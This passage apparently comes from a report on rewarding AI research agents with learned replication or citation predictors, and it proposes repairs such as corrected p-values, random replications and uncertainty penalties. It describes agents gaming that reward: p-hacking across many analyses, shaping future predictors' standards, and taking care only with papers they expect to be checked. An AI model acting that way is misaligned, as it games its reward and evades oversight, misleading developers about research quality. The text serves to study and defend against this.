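Retraining on the new counts corrects such errors only gradually. Suppose two topics are equally good, but the predictor forecasts ten more citations for papers on one of them. If each extra predicted citation attracts half a real one, those papers will receive five more citations. A predictor retrained on these counts will overrate the topic by five citations, and after another round by 2.5. If each extra predicted citation attracted a full real one, the false advantage would never shrink.

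Predictors can also learn from an incomplete record. If a developer submits only the papers with high forecasts, nobody finds out how the others would have done, so the predictor never learns which good papers it underrated. And if agents write a large share of new papers and tend to cite work in their own style, later predictors will learn partly from those citations.

Training with a fixed predictor does not reward an agent for influencing future predictors. If the predictor is regularly retrained, however, an agent that cared about how its later versions scored would have a reason to write papers that shifted the predictor's standards, even though the extra reward would go to later papers.

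### Proposed repairs

Some fixes give the predictor better information about how the agent obtained its results. One is to supply the logs and code along with the paper. In tests by Luo and colleagues, this raised an automated auditor's accuracy at spotting flawed research from 51% to 74%.

*Inference after coding agents* proposes correcting an agent's p-value by rerunning the agent on datasets that contain no real effect. A developer can rerun an agent many times, whereas a human researcher's decisions can't be repeated exactly. Suppose an agent reports a p-value of 0.003. If the same agent finds a result at least that strong in 120 of 1,000 such datasets, the corrected p-value is about 0.12. A replication predictor that used the corrected value would remove much of the reward for trying many analyses.

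Preregistration, in which researchers publish their analysis plan before seeing the results, is less effective when a language model does the analysis. A researcher can secretly try many prompts and then preregister the one that worked. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) therefore proposes committing to run the analysis with the next model, which nobody can have tried yet. An agent could still select among other parts of a study.

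Developers could update the predictor with outcomes of the agent's recent papers, as Reddy M and Karmakar did with computer programs, but probably only between training runs. They could also hide the forecast for a random share of papers to measure how much the forecast itself changes citations.

**Random real replications** give an unbiased check. Suppose a developer replicates each paper with probability *p*, chosen independently of its forecast *f*. Let *A* be 1 if the developer replicates the paper and 0 otherwise, and let *Y* be the result. The reward

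*f* + (*A*/*p*)(*Y* − *f*)

then has the same expected value as *Y*, even if the forecast is badly wrong.

For example, a paper that would fail to replicate might have a forecast of 0.7. If it has a 5% chance of being selected for replication, it receives 0.7 in 95% of cases and 0.7 − 0.7/0.05 = −13.3 in the other 5%. The average is zero, which is the correct reward. But the occasional huge penalties make training unstable, and papers selected for replication can't be rewarded until the result is known.

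Using random replications to monitor the predictor is more practical. If 1,000 papers have an average forecast of 0.70 and only 45% of a random 50 replicate, the forecasts are too high by about 25 percentage points, with a standard error of about seven. The developer could then stop training or retrain the predictor. The developer must choose the papers at random, because an agent that can predict which ones will be replicated could be careful only with those.

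**Uncertainty penalties** reduce the reward when several predictors disagree. One version takes the average of their forecasts and subtracts κ times the standard deviation. With κ = 1, a paper with an average forecast of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.15 receives 0.65. A paper with an average of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.02 receives a higher reward, 0.68.

The penalty helps only if the predictors make different mistakes. If they all learned from the same reviews and citations, they may all overrate the same fashionable topic and produce no penalty. They are also likely to disagree about original work, so a large κ would discourage such work. A developer could instead use disagreement to decide which papers to replicate more often, as long as every paper has some chance of being selected and the calculation uses each paper's own selection probability *p*.
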